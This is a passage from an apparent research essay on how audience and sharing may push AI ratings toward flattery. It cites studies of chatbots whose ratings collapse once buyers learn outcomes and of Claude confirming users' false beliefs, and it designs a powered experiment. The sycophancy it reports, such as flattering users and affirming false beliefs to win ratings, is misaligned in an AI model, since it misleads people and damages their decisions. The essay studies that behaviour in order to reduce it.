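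The company could also give less weight to ratings that users make just before they share an answer. In the earlier example, it received 10 ratings from users who planned to show the answer and 18 from everyone else. Counting each of the 10 as half a rating would cut their share of the total from 36 to 22 per cent, just below the 24 per cent at which flattery wins. The company can see when someone creates a share link, but it will miss most screenshots. If it recognised only five of the 10, halving the weight of those five would leave the whole group's share at 29 per cent. It would have to ignore the five altogether to reach 22 per cent.

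People also share some answers, such as a clear explanation of a tax rule, because they are useful. The company would lose good information if it discounted ratings of those answers too, so it should limit the change to praise, scores and verdicts.

Ratings made days later could show which answers users still find helpful. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two shopping chatbots trained on feedback from a language model playing the customer. One learned from ratings made right after the chat, and the other from ratings made after the simulated customer found out more about the purchase. The researchers then tested both with 200 people. People rated them almost equally right after the chat, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of five. Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64 per cent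 with the first and 23 per cent with the second.

These people learned the outcome within the same session, but quarrels rarely have such clear outcomes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, suggests that later ratings would reveal some harms and miss others. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed kept believing them. If a student still thinks a week later that her sister is a narcissist, she will probably still like the answer that agreed with her.

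The company could ask a random sample of users to rate an answer again a week after they first rated it. If ratings fell more for answers that users had shared than for similar ones they had not, this would suggest that the prospect of sharing had inflated the first rating. The second time, the company should ask how useful the answer was to the user, because otherwise the rating may reflect how many likes the answer received when it was posted.

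Better ratings may not remove much flattery, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy in three families of small open models as they were trained. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers, so companies may need to remove flattery from those examples too. But AI models already trained on preferences had written many of the examples, so people's ratings may still have contributed indirectly.

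### The missing experiment

To find out whether an audience makes people prefer flattery, researchers need to randomly assign people to keep an AI's answer private or show it to someone. Each participant could bring a page of their own writing and sign up with a friend who agrees to receive an answer. Before the first prompt, researchers would tell half the participants that everything will stay private and the other half that they will send one answer to their friend.

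All participants would use the same assistant for the same length of time while software recorded their prompts and retries. Raters who didn't know which group each participant was in would judge how strongly each prompt invited praise. At the end, each participant would see a candid and a flattering reply of similar length, in random order, and choose which one to keep or send. They would also rate how useful they personally found each reply. If the groups chose differently but gave similar ratings, the audience would have changed which replies people display but not how much they value them.

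A second version could use real conflicts, like those Cheng and colleagues asked people to recall. The answer should still go to a friend, because the other person in the conflict hasn't agreed to take part.

Suppose 50 per cent of people choose the flattering reply in private and 60 per cent when they are going to show it. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference (80 per cent power), and accept a 5 per cent risk of finding one that isn't real. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

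n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 384.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so each group needs about 390 people. For a rise from 50 to 57 per cent, the same formula gives 796, which is the number Klem and Peters calculated when planning their study.

About 7 per cent of the people recruited for the experiment on warning labels were not included in its analysis. With similar losses, researchers would need to recruit about 420 people per group. At that experiment's pay of $12 an hour, 840 half-hour sessions would cost about $5,000, before fees and any payment to the friends.

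Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 50 to 55 per cent, would require nearly 1,600 people per group, so an experiment with groups of 390 could easily miss it. Researchers could also add a third group whose friends receive the whole conversation. If those participants chose flattery less often than people who sent only the answer, including the conversation would have changed what users show as well as what viewers learn.
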